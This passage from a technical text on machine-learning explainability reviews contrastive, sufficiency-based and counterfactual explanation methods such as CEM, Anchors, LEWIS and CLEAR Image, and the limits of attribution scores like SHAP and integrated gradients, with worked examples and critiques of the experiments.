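Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Explanations based on the Missing*, applied a version of these ideas to neural networks with the Contrastive Explanations Method (CEM). They borrowed its two main terms, "pertinent positives" and "pertinent negatives", from medicine and criminology. In their example, a patient has a cough, a cold and a fever, which could mean flu or pneumonia. She has no sputum or chills, and their absence points to flu, so sputum and chills are pertinent negatives.

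A pertinent positive is a minimal part of the input that the classifier assigns to the same class when everything else is set to the baseline. A pertinent negative is a minimal addition that would change the class, so its absence supports the decision. Both depend on the baseline. Black is the natural choice for white digits on a black background. For colour images, Dhurandhar and colleagues suggest the most prominent pixel value, such as the median.

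CEM keeps the network's weights fixed and solves two optimisation problems. To find a pertinent negative of an input $x$ with class $P$, it searches for an addition $\delta$:

$$\min_{\delta}\; c\,L_{\text{neg}}(\delta) + \beta\lVert\delta\rVert_1 + \lVert\delta\rVert_2^2 + \gamma\,\lVert x + \delta - \mathrm{AE}(x+\delta)\rVert_2^2$$

$$L_{\text{neg}}(\delta) = \max\Big\{f_P(x+\delta) - \max_{k\neq P} f_k(x+\delta),\; -\kappa\Big\}$$

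The hinge loss $L_{\text{neg}}$ falls as the highest score among the other classes approaches and then exceeds the score of $P$. Like DiCE's hinge loss, it stops falling once the new class leads by a set margin, here $\kappa$. Any other class is acceptable, so the software chooses the foil.

The next two terms keep the addition small. The sum of absolute changes, $\lVert\delta\rVert_1$, pushes most entries of $\delta$ to exactly zero, and the sum of squares discourages large changes to single pixels. In the last term, AE is an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress images and reconstruct them. It reconstructs images well when they resemble its training images and badly when they don't, so its error roughly measures how unrealistic $x+\delta$ is. Where no good autoencoder is available, $\gamma$ is set to 0.

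For a pertinent positive, $\delta$ is the part of the input to keep, and the network receives nothing else:

$$\min_{\delta}\; c\,L_{\text{pos}}(\delta) + \beta\lVert\delta\rVert_1 + \lVert\delta\rVert_2^2 + \gamma\,\lVert \delta - \mathrm{AE}(\delta)\rVert_2^2$$

$$L_{\text{pos}}(\delta) = \max\Big\{\max_{k\neq P} f_k(\delta) - f_P(\delta),\; -\kappa\Big\}$$

This loss is low when $P$ scores higher than every other class, and the sparsity terms remove as much of the input as possible while $P$ still scores highest.

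Ordinary gradient descent rarely sets anything to exactly zero, so CEM uses a solver called FISTA (fast iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm). Each step works as follows:

1. Follow the gradient of every term except the sum of absolute changes.
2. Move every entry of $\delta$ towards zero by $\beta$, and set entries smaller than $\beta$ to zero. With $\beta = 0.1$, the value the authors used, entries of 0.30, 0.08 and −0.05 become 0.20, 0 and 0.
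3. Clip $\delta$ to the permitted range, so that a pertinent negative can only add to the input and a pertinent positive can only keep what is there.
4. Carry some momentum over from the previous step.

The program runs 1,000 steps for each of nine values of $c$. If no candidate in a run meets the class condition, it multiplies $c$ by ten for the next run. The program keeps the sparsest candidate that meets the condition.

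### Digits, invoices and brain scans

Dhurandhar and colleagues first tried CEM on a network that classifies handwritten digits with 99.4% accuracy. For one 3, the pertinent negative is a short horizontal line at the top, which would make the network classify it as a 5. For a 4 and a 7, the pertinent negatives are strokes that would make each a 9. The autoencoder made the explanations easier to read but larger than the minimum. Without it, a small part of the tail was enough for the network to recognise a 2. With it, the pertinent positive had a much thicker tail and more of the curve.

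The comparison with LRP and LIME on digits was made by eye. LRP's positive pixels mostly agreed with the pertinent positives, while LIME, which scores whole patches, marked most of each digit. Neither showed the strokes that must be absent, and many attribution methods cannot. When black is coded as zero, gradient times input multiplies the gradient by zero at every black pixel, and integrated gradients with a black baseline does the same, so a black pixel scores zero however much the decision depends on its staying black.

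The second test used a company's invoices, which a network sorted into low, medium and high risk with 91.6% accuracy. For one medium-risk invoice, the pertinent positive was that the vendor was registered with the company and the commodity was risky. The pertinent negative was that the vendor was not on a list of forbidden parties. CEM contrasted the invoice with the high-risk class because that class was closer than the low-risk class.

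Experts reviewed the explanations for 45 invoices. They accepted 90.3% of CEM's pertinent positives and 94.7% of its pertinent negatives. For LRP and LIME, features with positive scores stood in for pertinent positives, and the experts accepted 88.2% and 86.6% of these, respectively. CEM's lead over LRP is less than one invoice in 45. Most of these percentages don't correspond to a whole number of invoices out of 45, so they may be averages over several experts. Like the students' ratings of CCE, the experts' ratings show only that the explanations were convincing.

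The third dataset came from brain scans of 147 autistic and 146 non-autistic people. Each input was a table of correlations between the activity of 200 brain regions. For four of the five people the classifier labeled autistic, the pertinent positives mostly involved the brain's visual network. For all five, the pertinent negatives mostly involved the default mode network, a group of regions that is active at rest. The pattern was reversed for five people classified as typical. LRP gave the visual network positive scores for only two of the five people classified as autistic.

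Dhurandhar and colleagues take this as a sign that CEM is better, because its explanations agree with earlier findings about autism. This argument is weak because the classifier was right only 61% of the time, and an accurate explanation of a poor classifier may well disagree with neuroscience. LIME is missing from this comparison because the researchers found no sensible way to divide the tables into patches.

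In all three tests, every pertinent positive kept the original class and every pertinent negative changed it. These perfect scores confirm that the solver worked, because it selects candidates by whether they meet these conditions.

### A pertinent negative is a counterfactual

Artelt and Hammer point out that the search for a pertinent negative is already familiar. They write it as

$$\min_{\delta}\; \lVert\delta\rVert_1 \quad \text{with } h(x+\delta) = y' \neq h(x)$$

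Substituting $x' = x + \delta$ turns the search for a pertinent negative into a search for a counterfactual, the input of class $y'$ nearest to $x$ by summed absolute change. Any method for finding counterfactuals, including the fast linear programs available for linear classifiers, can therefore find pertinent negatives.

Their formula drops the requirement that $\delta$ only add to the input, but that requirement rules out some counterfactuals. In the three-feature example, the input (1, 1, 1) has two counterfactuals in which every change is needed, (0, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 0), but no pertinent negative, because every feature is already present. At (1, 0, 0), where the output is 0, adding either $x_2$ or $x_3$ is a pertinent negative. A pertinent negative is therefore a counterfactual that only adds features, so CEM's claim to novelty is stronger for pertinent positives.

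A pertinent positive can be empty. At (1, 0, 0) the output is 0, and it is also 0 when every feature is absent, so the smallest pertinent positive contains no features. Artelt and Hammer note that this happens whenever the baseline has the same class as the input. They suggest giving only the pertinent negative in such cases, or forcing the search to keep certain features. In a two-class problem like loan approval, the baseline always belongs to one of the classes, so this affects every input in that class.

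Artelt and Hammer also found that a search for sparsity can shrink the values of the features it keeps. For the linear model from the section on counterfactuals, $f(x) = 3x_1 + x_2 - 2$, at the input (1, 1), the sparsest point that stays on the same side of the boundary is (2/3, 0), which turns off $x_2$ but also lowers $x_1$. They therefore add a second step, which keeps the absent features absent and moves the others back towards their original values. In this example, it restores $x_1$ to 1.

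### Enough against which background?

The result, $x_1 = 1$ with $x_2$ turned off, is a pertinent positive. Setting $x_1 = 1$ is enough for the class if $x_2$ is always at least −1. If $x_2$ can be −2, the logit is −1 there and the class changes. A pertinent positive is tested on only one background, so it may not be a sufficient set, which must give the same class on all of them.

CEM's own pertinent negatives show that a pertinent positive need not be sufficient in the logical sense. When adding a line at the top turns a 3 into a 5, all the ink of the 3 is still there, so neither that ink nor any part of it is sufficient for "3". A sufficient set would have to include the fact that some pixels near the top are black. The logical definition allows this because it treats an absent feature as one with the value 0, which can belong to a sufficient set like any other. Dhurandhar and colleagues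 also describe pertinent positives as "necessary", which is wrong in general. In the three-feature example, {1, 2} and {1, 3} are both pertinent positives at (1, 1, 1), so feature 2 can be in a pertinent positive without being necessary.

One improvement is to test more backgrounds. In *EXP-CAM*, Suhail, Anand and Sethi (2025) train a small network from scratch for each photograph to produce a mask of pixels to keep. The training objective rewards masks that are small and connected and that keep the classifier's internal activations similar. They also fill the area outside the mask with random noise and penalise any loss of the original class. In one example, 5% of the pixels in a dog photograph were enough to preserve the classification, and the classifier's confidence in the breed rose from 0.26 to 0.53 when the rest were removed. Another mask included the dog's leash, probably because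 the classifier had learned to associate leashes with dogs.

Suhail and colleagues show masks that are tighter than Grad-CAM's heatmaps on five photographs, but they set the weights of the objective separately for each photograph. The weight on small masks alone ranged from 5.3 to 80. The comparison therefore shows what a carefully tuned mask can look like, not what a user would usually get. Random noise also covers few of the backgrounds that matter, and would almost never produce the line that turns a 3 into a 5.

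### Anchors

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, replace the fixed background with a probability distribution. An anchor is a rule that holds for the input and nearly guarantees the class. If $\mathcal{D}(z \mid A)$ is the distribution of altered inputs that satisfy rule $A$, then $A$ is an anchor when

$$\Pr_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(z\mid A)}\big[h(z) = h(x)\big] \ge \tau$$

"Anchors: High-Precision Model-Agnostic Explanations" sets the required precision, $\tau$, to 0.95. For the review "This movie is not bad", the anchor is the pair of words "not" and "bad". When the program replaces the other words with similar words of the same part of speech, the model still nearly always predicts a positive review. LIME gives "not" a positive weight in this sentence, which could mislead a reader about reviews that say "not good", where the word doesn't favor a positive prediction. The anchor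 applies only to sentences that contain both "not" and "bad".

The search starts with an empty rule, which applies to every input, and adds one condition at a time. At each stage it must find the candidate with the highest precision, but testing a candidate requires running the model on many samples. The program therefore concentrates its samples on two candidates, the one that looks best so far and the one that could still turn out better. This is a standard solution to a multi-armed bandit problem. The search stops when a rule meets the precision requirement with high probability. Rules that apply to more inputs are preferable, and short rules usually apply to more inputs, so the simplest version of the search looks for a short rule.

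Whether a set of features is an anchor depends on the data distribution as well as the model. In the three-feature example, suppose that $x_2$ and $x_3$ are each 1 with probability 0.8, independently. Given $x_1 = 1$, the output is 1 unless both are 0, so the precision is 1 − 0.2² = 0.96, and {1} is an anchor. If the probability is 0.5 instead, the precision is 0.75 and {1} is not an anchor. {1} is not a sufficient set in either case.

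Unlikely backgrounds can be informative, though, because they test a network on pictures that no realistic test set would include. To explain why an image network predicted "beagle", Ribeiro and colleagues kept a few patches of the dog and superimposed other photographs on the rest. The network still predicted "beagle" with over 90% confidence when the dog was underwater, in the sky or had a human body.

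### Proving that a set is sufficient

A proof of sufficiency has to cover every possible background. A neural network verifier can provide one, because it takes a network and a region of input space and either proves that the class is the same throughout the region or finds an exception. To find a minimal sufficient set, a program can start with every feature fixed and release them one at a time, using the verifier after each release to check whether the class can now change. If it can, the program fixes that feature again. Otherwise, the feature stays free.

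In the three-feature example, releasing feature 3 is safe because the sum stays at 0.5 or more. Also releasing either feature 1 or feature 2 could bring the sum below 0.5, so the result is {1, 2}. If the program had started with feature 2, the result would have been {1, 3}. One pass through the features is enough to find a minimal set, because a feature that is unsafe to release remains unsafe after other features are released.

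For images, most of this work weakens the guarantee. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) defines sufficiency within a radius, so the free pixels can move only a limited distance from their original values. This limit can change which features are sufficient. In an example from Izza and Marques-Silva, a classifier outputs class 1 when $0 < x_1 < 2$ and $4x_1 \ge x_2 + x_3$, and the input is (1, 1, 1). If the features can take any value, only {1, 2, 3} is sufficient, since a large enough $x_2$ or $x_3$ breaks the second condition. If the absolute changes can add up to at most 1, feature 1 is sufficient alone. If the radius is too small to contain any adversarial examples, the empty set is sufficient, so the explanation contains no features.

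In the experiments on digits, no pixel could change by more than 0.08 to 0.15, which is too little to turn a white stroke black. A set of pixels that is sufficient in this sense keeps the classification the same under small changes elsewhere in the image, but doesn't necessarily do so when the other strokes are removed, as a pertinent positive must.

The verifier also has to consider inputs that never occur. In *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022) extract rules from the data, such as "every husband is married", and exclude inputs that break them. For small neural networks that predict income, this cut the average size of the smallest sufficient sets from 7.5 features to 3.0. The smallest contrastive sets grew from 1.4 features to 2.2, because a change that breaks a rule no longer counts. For instance, a man's status can't change to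 "married" while the form still says he lives outside a family.

Yu and colleagues then checked how often the features chosen by popular methods formed a sufficient set. They used networks whose weights could take only two values, which makes logical analysis easier.

| Method | Sufficient for all inputs | Sufficient for inputs that obey the rules |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 8% | 48% |
| SHAP | 59% | 95% |
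| Anchors | 7% | 70% |

SHAP's lead may be partly due to the size of its feature sets. Yu and colleagues counted every feature whose score supported the decision, and a large set is more likely to be sufficient. For all three methods, most of the correct sets were larger than necessary. Anchors need only 95% precision on their own distribution, so failing this test doesn't mean they missed that threshold.

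However, excluding impossible inputs can mislead anyone who wants to know how a model combines its inputs. In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, a model with features $a$, $b$ and $c$ outputs 1 when at least two of them are 1, and the input is (1, 1, 0). If the rules state that $a$ and $b$ are both 1 whenever $c$ is 0, then $c = 0$ is a sufficient set by itself. This explanation is correct for the model and the data together, but it cites only the feature that counts against the output.

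### How far proofs scale

Proofs are still practical only for small or specially built networks. Izza and Marques-Silva speed up the search by testing groups of features at once and running 30 verifiers in parallel. On their largest digit network, finding one contrastive set took about 16 minutes on average, while a version that ran one query at a time found none within four hours. The sets averaged 572 of each image's 784 pixels, which is too many for a person to learn anything from.

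In *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification*, Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues (2025) generalize this by using inequalities to describe a region of inputs and proving that they all get the same class, rather than fixing some features at exact values. If the three features of the running example could take any value from 0 to 1, one such region would be $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 + x_3 \ge 1$. It includes everything that {1, 2} and {1, 3} cover, as well as points like (1, 0.5, 0.5), and it shows that $x_2$ and $x_3$ can substitute for each other.

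The method encodes the network as logical constraints, then adds the claims that the input is $x$ and that the output is some class other than the network's prediction for $x$. These cannot all be true, and a solver produces a proof of the contradiction. Craig interpolation extracts from the proof a condition weaker than "the input is $x$" that still rules out every other class. This takes one solver call instead of one per feature. The method took 0.04 seconds for a heart-attack model with 13 inputs and 50 hidden neurons, and about 10 seconds for a digit network with 784 inputs and 200 hidden neurons.

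The regions are hard to read because they take about 50 inequalities to describe for the heart model and from 209 to over 67,000 for the digits, depending on the version of the technique. Labbaf and colleagues could reduce one version of the heart explanations to about four inequalities, taking 17 seconds for each explanation, but the reduction timed out on the larger models. Running time hardly grew with image size, but it rose sharply as the number of hidden layers increased from one to four.

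*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) scales to convolutional networks with hundreds of thousands of neurons. It uses networks trained to be provably robust, which are easier to verify, and a relaxed definition that allows for pixels the verifier can't decide.

Another approach is to design the classifier so that proofs are easy. A neural additive model runs a small network on each feature separately and adds up the results. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) verifies these networks one by one, which takes far fewer queries, and the number grows only logarithmically with the problem's size. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (November 2026) extends the work to models that also include interactions between features. It proves that for these models, finding the smallest sufficient set, rather than just one from which no feature can be removed,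 is at least as hard as any problem in a class believed to be harder than NP. It also states that verifiers still do not scale to state-of-the-art networks. For a large image classifier, a claim that a region is sufficient therefore still rests on a sample of backgrounds.

### Several causes, each enough alone

CLEAR Image chooses its background to match the question. White, Ngan and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Counterfactual Visual Explanations With Overdetermination*, designed it for cases such as a chest X-ray that a network classifies as diseased. To explain why it is diseased rather than healthy, the method works as follows:

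1. Use a generative adversarial network (a generator that trains by trying to fool a second network) to produce a healthy version of the X-ray.
2. Divide the X-ray into segments, guided by the differences between the two images. Add segments elsewhere, because the differences can miss regions that matter to the classifier.
3. Replace up to four segments at a time with their healthy counterparts and record the classifier's probability of disease. Note the minimal replacements that change the class.
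4. Fit a logistic regression to these results and some further random replacements. Each segment counts as 1 if it is original and 0 if it is healthy, and its coefficient is its score.
5. Compare the regression's predictions with the classifier's actual output for the replacements from step 3.

The minimal replacements are contrastive sets, except that each segment has only one alternative value. Step 4 adds an equation that covers all the combinations. White and colleagues follow the philosopher James Woodward, who holds that an explanation should show how an outcome depends on its causes. A list of counterfactuals without an equation does not do this.

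In one X-ray, the regression has an intercept of −4.9, so the probability of disease with every segment replaced by its healthy version is $1/(1+e^{4.9})$, or about 0.01. For a probability above 0.99, the intercept and the coefficients of the restored segments must add up to more than 4.6. Segment 9 has a coefficient of 11.7, so restoring it alone brings the total to 6.8, which is enough. Restoring segment 11 alone is also enough. The decision is overdetermined, meaning it has several causes, each sufficient without the others. The standard example in philosophy is a firing squad in which each shot alone would have killed the prisoner.

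White and colleagues conclude that restoring segment 9 guarantees the result whatever happens to the other segments. This is true only if no combination of the other segments subtracts more than 2.2 from the total. The guarantee also applies to the regression, which only approximates the classifier. The approximation was close where they checked it. Replacing segments 4, 9, 11 and 12 together was a minimal change that switched the X-ray's classification to healthy, and for this change the regression predicted a probability of 0.08, compared with the classifier's 0.09.

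Methods that remove one thing at a time miss causes when the output is overdetermined. Zhang and colleagues' method for misclassified images, for example, would give both causes a score of zero. LIME removes several things at once but fits a linear model, which can't represent overdetermination. If a classifier outputs 1 when either of two segments is present, the best linear fit to the four combinations, weighted equally, is $0.25 + 0.5z_1 + 0.5z_2$. This predicts 0.75 for one segment and 1.25 for both, though the classifier outputs 1 in each case. A logistic curve can fit both cases because it levels off near 1.

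White and colleagues first tested the method on synthetic images, which count as diseased if they contain a square and also either a triangle or a thin-lined ellipse. This rule has the same form as the three-feature example, with the square as feature 1. In the example they show, the regression recovered the rule that the square is necessary but is sufficient only when combined with at least one of the other two shapes.

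For the X-rays, a doctor marked the signs of fluid around the lungs in 95 images. The researchers divided each image into 49 squares and checked them in order of the score a method gave them, highest first, until they had found every marked region. They graded the method by the share of checked squares that contained a marked region. CLEAR Image outperformed methods including Grad-CAM and LIME by an average of 27% on the X-rays and 31% on the synthetic images. It found overdetermination in 17% of the X-rays. In 5% of them, no replacement of four or fewer segments changed the class.

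CLEAR Image's advantage on the X-rays probably comes partly from the set-up. The generator altered the whole image, so White and colleagues kept its changes only inside the lungs, which a separate network had outlined. This restricted CLEAR Image to the relevant area, while Grad-CAM and LIME had no such restriction. White and colleagues consider this a strength because users can focus the explanation on relevant parts of the image. But if the classifier had relied partly on a marker at the edge of the X-ray, the explanation would have left the marker out, and the score would not have dropped, because it measures agreement with the doctor.

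## Whether attribution scores predict the effect of changing a feature

People often assume that changing the feature with the top attribution score would change the decision, and that a feature with a score near zero doesn't matter. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of cancer trials that concluded that eligibility rules with Shapley values close to zero had no effect on its measure of patients' survival.

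The second assumption can fail with only two features. In an example from Mothilal and Tan, the features range from 0 to 1, and a classifier outputs 1 when $0.45x_1 + 0.1x_2 \ge 0.5$. At the input (1, 1), the sum is 0.55. Lowering $x_1$ to 0.88 changes the decision, and so does lowering $x_2$ to 0.49.

| Method | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.34 | 0.07 |
| SHAP, with the median input as baseline | 1.00 | 0.00 |
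| SHAP, with the training data as baseline | 0.69 | 0.28 |
| Share of DiCE's counterfactuals that change the feature | 0.975 | 0.967 |

In the second row, $x_2$ has a score of zero because SHAP replaces an absent $x_2$ with its median, 0.5, which is just enough to keep the output at 1 when $x_1 = 1$. SHAP does not test $x_2 = 0.49$, which would change the output.

### Necessity and sufficiency by degrees

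Strict necessity and sufficiency allow no exceptions, so few features of a real network meet them. Mothilal and Tan replace them with proportions, drawing on Joseph Halpern's theory of what makes one event the cause of another. For feature $j$ of an input with class $y^*$, the two proportions are

$$\alpha_j = \Pr(\text{the class changes when only } x_j \text{ changes})$$

$$\beta_j = \Pr(\text{the class stays } y^* \text{ when } x_j \text{ is fixed and the other features vary})$$

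A high $\alpha_j$ means the feature's value is nearly necessary for the class, and a high $\beta_j$ means it is nearly sufficient. In the three-feature example of the previous section, with the threshold at 0.5, feature 1 preserves the class on three of the four possible backgrounds, so its $\beta$ is 0.75. Mothilal and Tan argue that counterfactual methods search for features with a high $\alpha$, while LIME and SHAP come closer to estimating $\beta$.

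Trying every combination of values takes too long, so the experiments rely on a search for counterfactuals. Let $V$ be the share of the requested counterfactuals that the search delivers, counting only distinct ones that reach the other class. Then

$$\text{necessity}_j = V(\text{only } j \text{ may change})$$

$$\text{sufficiency}_j = V(\text{all may change}) - V(\text{all but } j \text{ may change})$$

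Mothilal and Tan used LIME and SHAP to rank the features of 200 test inputs from each of three datasets. They then searched for between one and eight counterfactuals per input using two methods, DiCE and that of Wachter and colleagues.

On German-Credit, which has 20 features, none of the three top-ranked features had a necessity above 50%, and it was often below 30%. A search that could change any feature except the top three almost always found a counterfactual. Results on Adult-Income, which has eight features, were similar but less pronounced. LendingClub also has eight features, but one of them, the grade the lending company assigns to each loan, dominates the model. LIME ranked it first for 98% of inputs and SHAP for 73%. On this dataset, changing only LIME's top feature nearly always produced a counterfactual, as long as the researchers asked for only one.

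The rankings had some value, since necessity generally fell from the first feature to the third. The exception was LIME's second feature on Adult-Income, usually education, which was out of order. Sufficiency, however, was close to zero on Adult-Income and German-Credit. With DiCE, it stayed below 20% even for the loan grade.

The sufficiency figures deserve little weight because $\beta$ measures how often the class stays the same when the other features vary, while a search looks for cases in which it changes. In the three-feature example, a search that holds feature 1 fixed will find the one background in four that changes the class, so the measured sufficiency is 0 although $\beta$ is 0.75. With seven or 19 other features to vary, a search will almost always find such a background.

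The necessity measure also gives low scores to some features when it requires many counterfactuals. A feature with two possible values can supply only one alternative, so its necessity can't exceed 1/8 when the search must return eight. Changing 17 features together would also be expected to have more effect than changing one. Even with these caveats, the popular reading of attribution scores fails on German-Credit, where changing the top feature usually didn't change the decision.

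### Three methods and one hospital

Mothilal and Tan also ranked features by how often each one changes in the counterfactuals for an input. On German-Credit, the correlation between DiCE's ranking and those of LIME and SHAP was below 0.25, and it was negative in some runs. Two features that LIME ranked 13th and 18th on average were DiCE's top two for 98% of inputs.

The methods disagreed more on a network that predicts whether an emergency patient will be admitted to hospital. It uses 222 features: 13 from triage, which record how ill the patient is on arrival, nine demographic ones such as race and insurance status, and 200 that each record whether the patient has a particular complaint. On average, DiCE ranked the triage features highest, LIME ranked the complaints highest, and SHAP ranked the demographic features highest. LIME and SHAP scores were almost uncorrelated. An auditor who used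 only LIME might therefore conclude that demographics hardly matter to this model, even though SHAP's scores would have prompted an investigation.

SHAP's ranking is probably due partly to its baseline. For the smaller datasets, the researchers used the median input as the baseline. If they did the same here, the baseline value for a complaint would be "absent", because most patients have few of the 200 complaints. A complaint that the patient doesn't have would then score exactly zero, however much adding it would change the prediction. The researchers also gave tied features the worst rank in the tie, so all these zeros would rank at the bottom.

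Changing the feature LIME ranked third produced almost twice as many counterfactuals as changing the one it ranked first or second. For about 26% of patients, the third-ranked feature was the Emergency Severity Index, the triage nurse's rating of how urgent the case is. That rating is unlikely to matter less to admission than the two features LIME ranked above it, and DiCE placed it in the top ten for more than 60% of patients.

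### LEWIS and the causal diagram

All these tests change some inputs and hold the others fixed, as if a person's savings had nothing to do with her age. Galhotra, Pradhan and Salimi (2021), in *Explaining Black-Box Algorithms Using Probabilistic Contrastive Counterfactuals*, let a change in one feature carry over to the features it influences. Their system, LEWIS, takes its name from the philosopher David Lewis. Write $o$ for approval and $o'$ for rejection, $x$ for a better value of feature $X$ and $x'$ for a worse one, and $k$ for whatever else is known about the person or group. The scores are

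$$\mathrm{NEC} = \Pr(o'_{X \leftarrow x'} \mid x, o, k), \qquad \mathrm{SUF} = \Pr(o_{X \leftarrow x} \mid x', o', k)$$

where the subscript means "if $X$ had been set to this value". The necessity score looks at people whom the model approved and gives the probability that it would have rejected them with the worse value. The sufficiency score looks at people whom it rejected and gives the probability that the better value would have got them approved. In one example, an approved applicant has a necessity score of 53% for credit history. A rejected applicant has a sufficiency score of 28% for the purpose of the loan, so stating a different purpose would have given her a 28% chance.

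LEWIS uses "necessary" and "sufficient" differently from Mothilal and Tan. If changing a loan's purpose reverses a rejection, Mothilal and Tan count the old purpose as necessary for the rejection, whereas in LEWIS the new purpose counts as sufficient for approval.

Past decisions alone aren't enough to estimate these probabilities, because nobody observes the same applicant with both values. LEWIS also needs a causal diagram, which has an arrow from each variable to those it directly influences, but it doesn't need the equations that describe those influences. With the diagram, it can compute upper and lower bounds on the scores. To compute exact scores, it also needs monotonicity, the assumption that changing $x'$ to $x$ never turns an approval into a rejection.

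If the user has no diagram, LEWIS assumes monotonicity and also that no third factor influences both $X$ and the decision. The scores then reduce to

$$\mathrm{NEC} = \frac{\Pr(o' \mid x') - \Pr(o' \mid x)}{\Pr(o \mid x)}, \qquad \mathrm{SUF} = \frac{\Pr(o \mid x) - \Pr(o \mid x')}{\Pr(o' \mid x')}$$

Suppose a lender approves 80% of applicants with high savings and 50% of those with low savings. Of every 100 high savers, 80 get the loan and 50 would have got it even with low savings, so the necessity score is 30/80, or 0.375. Of every 100 low savers, 50 are refused and 30 of those would have got the loan with high savings, so the sufficiency score is 30/50, or 0.6. Without the monotonicity assumption, the necessity score could be anything from 0.375 to 0.625.

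Now suppose the model looks only at age and approves everyone over 40, and that 80% of high savers but only 50% of low savers are over 40. The approval rates are the same as before. If the diagram has arrows from age to both savings and the decision, LEWIS compares people of the same age, and both scores for savings fall to zero. If either arrow is missing, LEWIS can report an effect that savings does not have.

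LEWIS can also score a feature that the model never receives. Galhotra and colleagues mention an online shop that set prices by the customer's distance from competitors' stores. The algorithm didn't use income, but poorer customers lived further away and so paid more. In a test on synthetic credit data, age and sex affected the output only through savings and account status. SHAP scored both close to zero, while LEWIS recovered their indirect effects. SHAP's scores reasonably describe how the model uses its inputs, but they would mislead someone asking whether older applicants get better treatment because of their age.

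On the synthetic data, LEWIS's estimates stayed within 5% of the true scores under mild violations of monotonicity. On real datasets the true scores are unknown, so Galhotra and colleagues could only check that the results agreed with earlier studies and intuition.

### The same score for opposite behaviour

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that if an attribution method is complete and linear, as SHAP and integrated gradients are, its scores are not reliable guides to the effect of changing a feature, even when computed exactly. Complete has the same meaning as before, except that when there are several baseline inputs, the average output over them replaces $f(x')$. Linear means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

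The theorem concerns someone who wants to know how the output responds as feature $j$ moves within a distance $\delta$ of its present value. She has two hypotheses, for instance that the output rises with the feature and that it falls, and she decides between them using only the attribution scores. Her specificity is the probability that she recognises a rising model, and her sensitivity is the probability that she recognises a falling one, each taken for the model on which she does worst. Whatever rule she uses,

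$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each, and always answering "rising" gives 1 and 0, so no rule beats guessing.

The proof requires some of the baseline to lie outside the neighbourhood in question, as an all-black image or a set of training examples normally does. It also requires the class of possible models to be able to combine any behaviour inside the neighbourhood with piecewise linear behaviour outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size can do this.

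One feature is enough to see why the theorem holds. Suppose a lender's model uses only income, the baseline is an income of 0, and the applicant's income is 2. Completeness forces the score to equal $f(2) - f(0)$, so nothing else about the model can affect it. Here are four possible models:

| Model | Output as income goes from 0 to 2 | Just around 2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | climbs steadily from 0 to 1 | rises by 0.5 per unit | 1 |
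| B | climbs from 0 to 1.5 at an income of 1.5, then drops to 1 | falls by 1 per unit | 1 |
| C | climbs from 0 to 1 at an income of 1, then stays there | flat | 1 |
| D | sinks from 1 to 0.75 at an income of 1.5, then climbs back to 1 | rises by 0.5 per unit | 0 |

A, B and C have the same score, but a little more income would help the applicant under A, hurt her under B and make no difference under C. D behaves exactly like A near her income, but its score is zero.

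Averaging over many baselines doesn't make the score a reliable guide to the effect of changing a feature. Bilodeau and colleagues illustrate the theorem with an input of 0.1 and a baseline spread evenly between −1 and 1, so the score is $f(0.1)$ minus the average output. Suppose that between −0.1 and 0.3 one model rises with slope 1 and another falls with slope −1, that both equal zero at 0.1, and that both are flat to the left of −0.1. If the first drops by 8 per unit to the right of 0.3 and the second by about 8.3, both score 1, although a small increase in the input raises one output and lowers the other. The proof relies on the same kind of adjustment far from the input.

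The plain gradient does distinguish A, B and C, with slopes of 0.5, −1 and 0. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient always works for small enough changes. It fails for larger ones. For example, C's slope of zero does not show that the output starts to fall once income drops below 1.

### How much the theorem rules out

The theorem doesn't apply to linear models, or to any class too simple for a model's behaviour to vary freely away from the input. It is also a worst-case result, showing that some models have misleading scores for any given behaviour near the input, but not that training tends to produce such models.

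Bilodeau and colleagues also give an average-case result. For the models $f(x) = ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution, they find that the score and the slope at $x = 1$ have opposite signs in more than a quarter of cases. However, they assume in the calculation that the baseline's average is zero, a condition missing from the statement of the result. With $n = 2$ and a single baseline at 0.8, which satisfies the stated conditions, the signs differ in only about 2% of cases, so the rate evidently depends heavily on the distance between the baseline and the input.

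The experiments used ten trained networks for each of five tabular and three image datasets. One task was to predict whether raising a feature slightly would increase the output more than lowering it. Another was to predict whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing in almost every case. Gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular tasks, but no method worked on the images.

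Some of this failure comes from how the researchers interpreted the scores. On the first task, they took a high positive score to mean that raising the feature would raise the output. That is wrong even in a linear model such as the lender's, where a feature with a positive weight scores below zero whenever its value is below the baseline. SHAP would therefore do badly on this task even if the networks were linear. Integrated gradients did better when the baseline was each feature's minimum instead of its mean, which fits this explanation because no value lies below the minimum. Dividing each score by the feature's difference from its baseline would have been a fairer test, although under the theorem that rule has no guarantee either. The image results have little bearing on practice, since each feature was a single pixel and few people want to know what happens when one pixel gets slightly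 brighter.

Still, many people do naively read attribution scores as predictions of what happens when a feature changes, when they could simply change the feature and run the model. Suppose the output can't change by more than 1 per unit of the feature, and we want to know whether it moves by at least 0.01 anywhere within a range of 0.05. If it does, it must differ from its original value over at least a fifth of that range. Each query at a random point in the range then has at least a one in five chance of revealing the change, and 11 queries have a better than 90% chance. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features changed together. For ten features, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate roughly 20,000 evaluations, which is feasible for a small network but a lot for one explanation.

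Querying the model forces people to state their question precisely, including how far the feature may move and what happens to the other features. A counterfactual search queries the model more efficiently, but it is not guaranteed to find every change that matters.

### Scores made from counterfactuals

Several methods try to combine counterfactual explanation with feature attribution by computing attribution scores from counterfactuals. The main advantage of a counterfactual is that anyone can check it by running the changed input through the classifier. The scores keep this advantage only if they come with inputs that can be tested this way.

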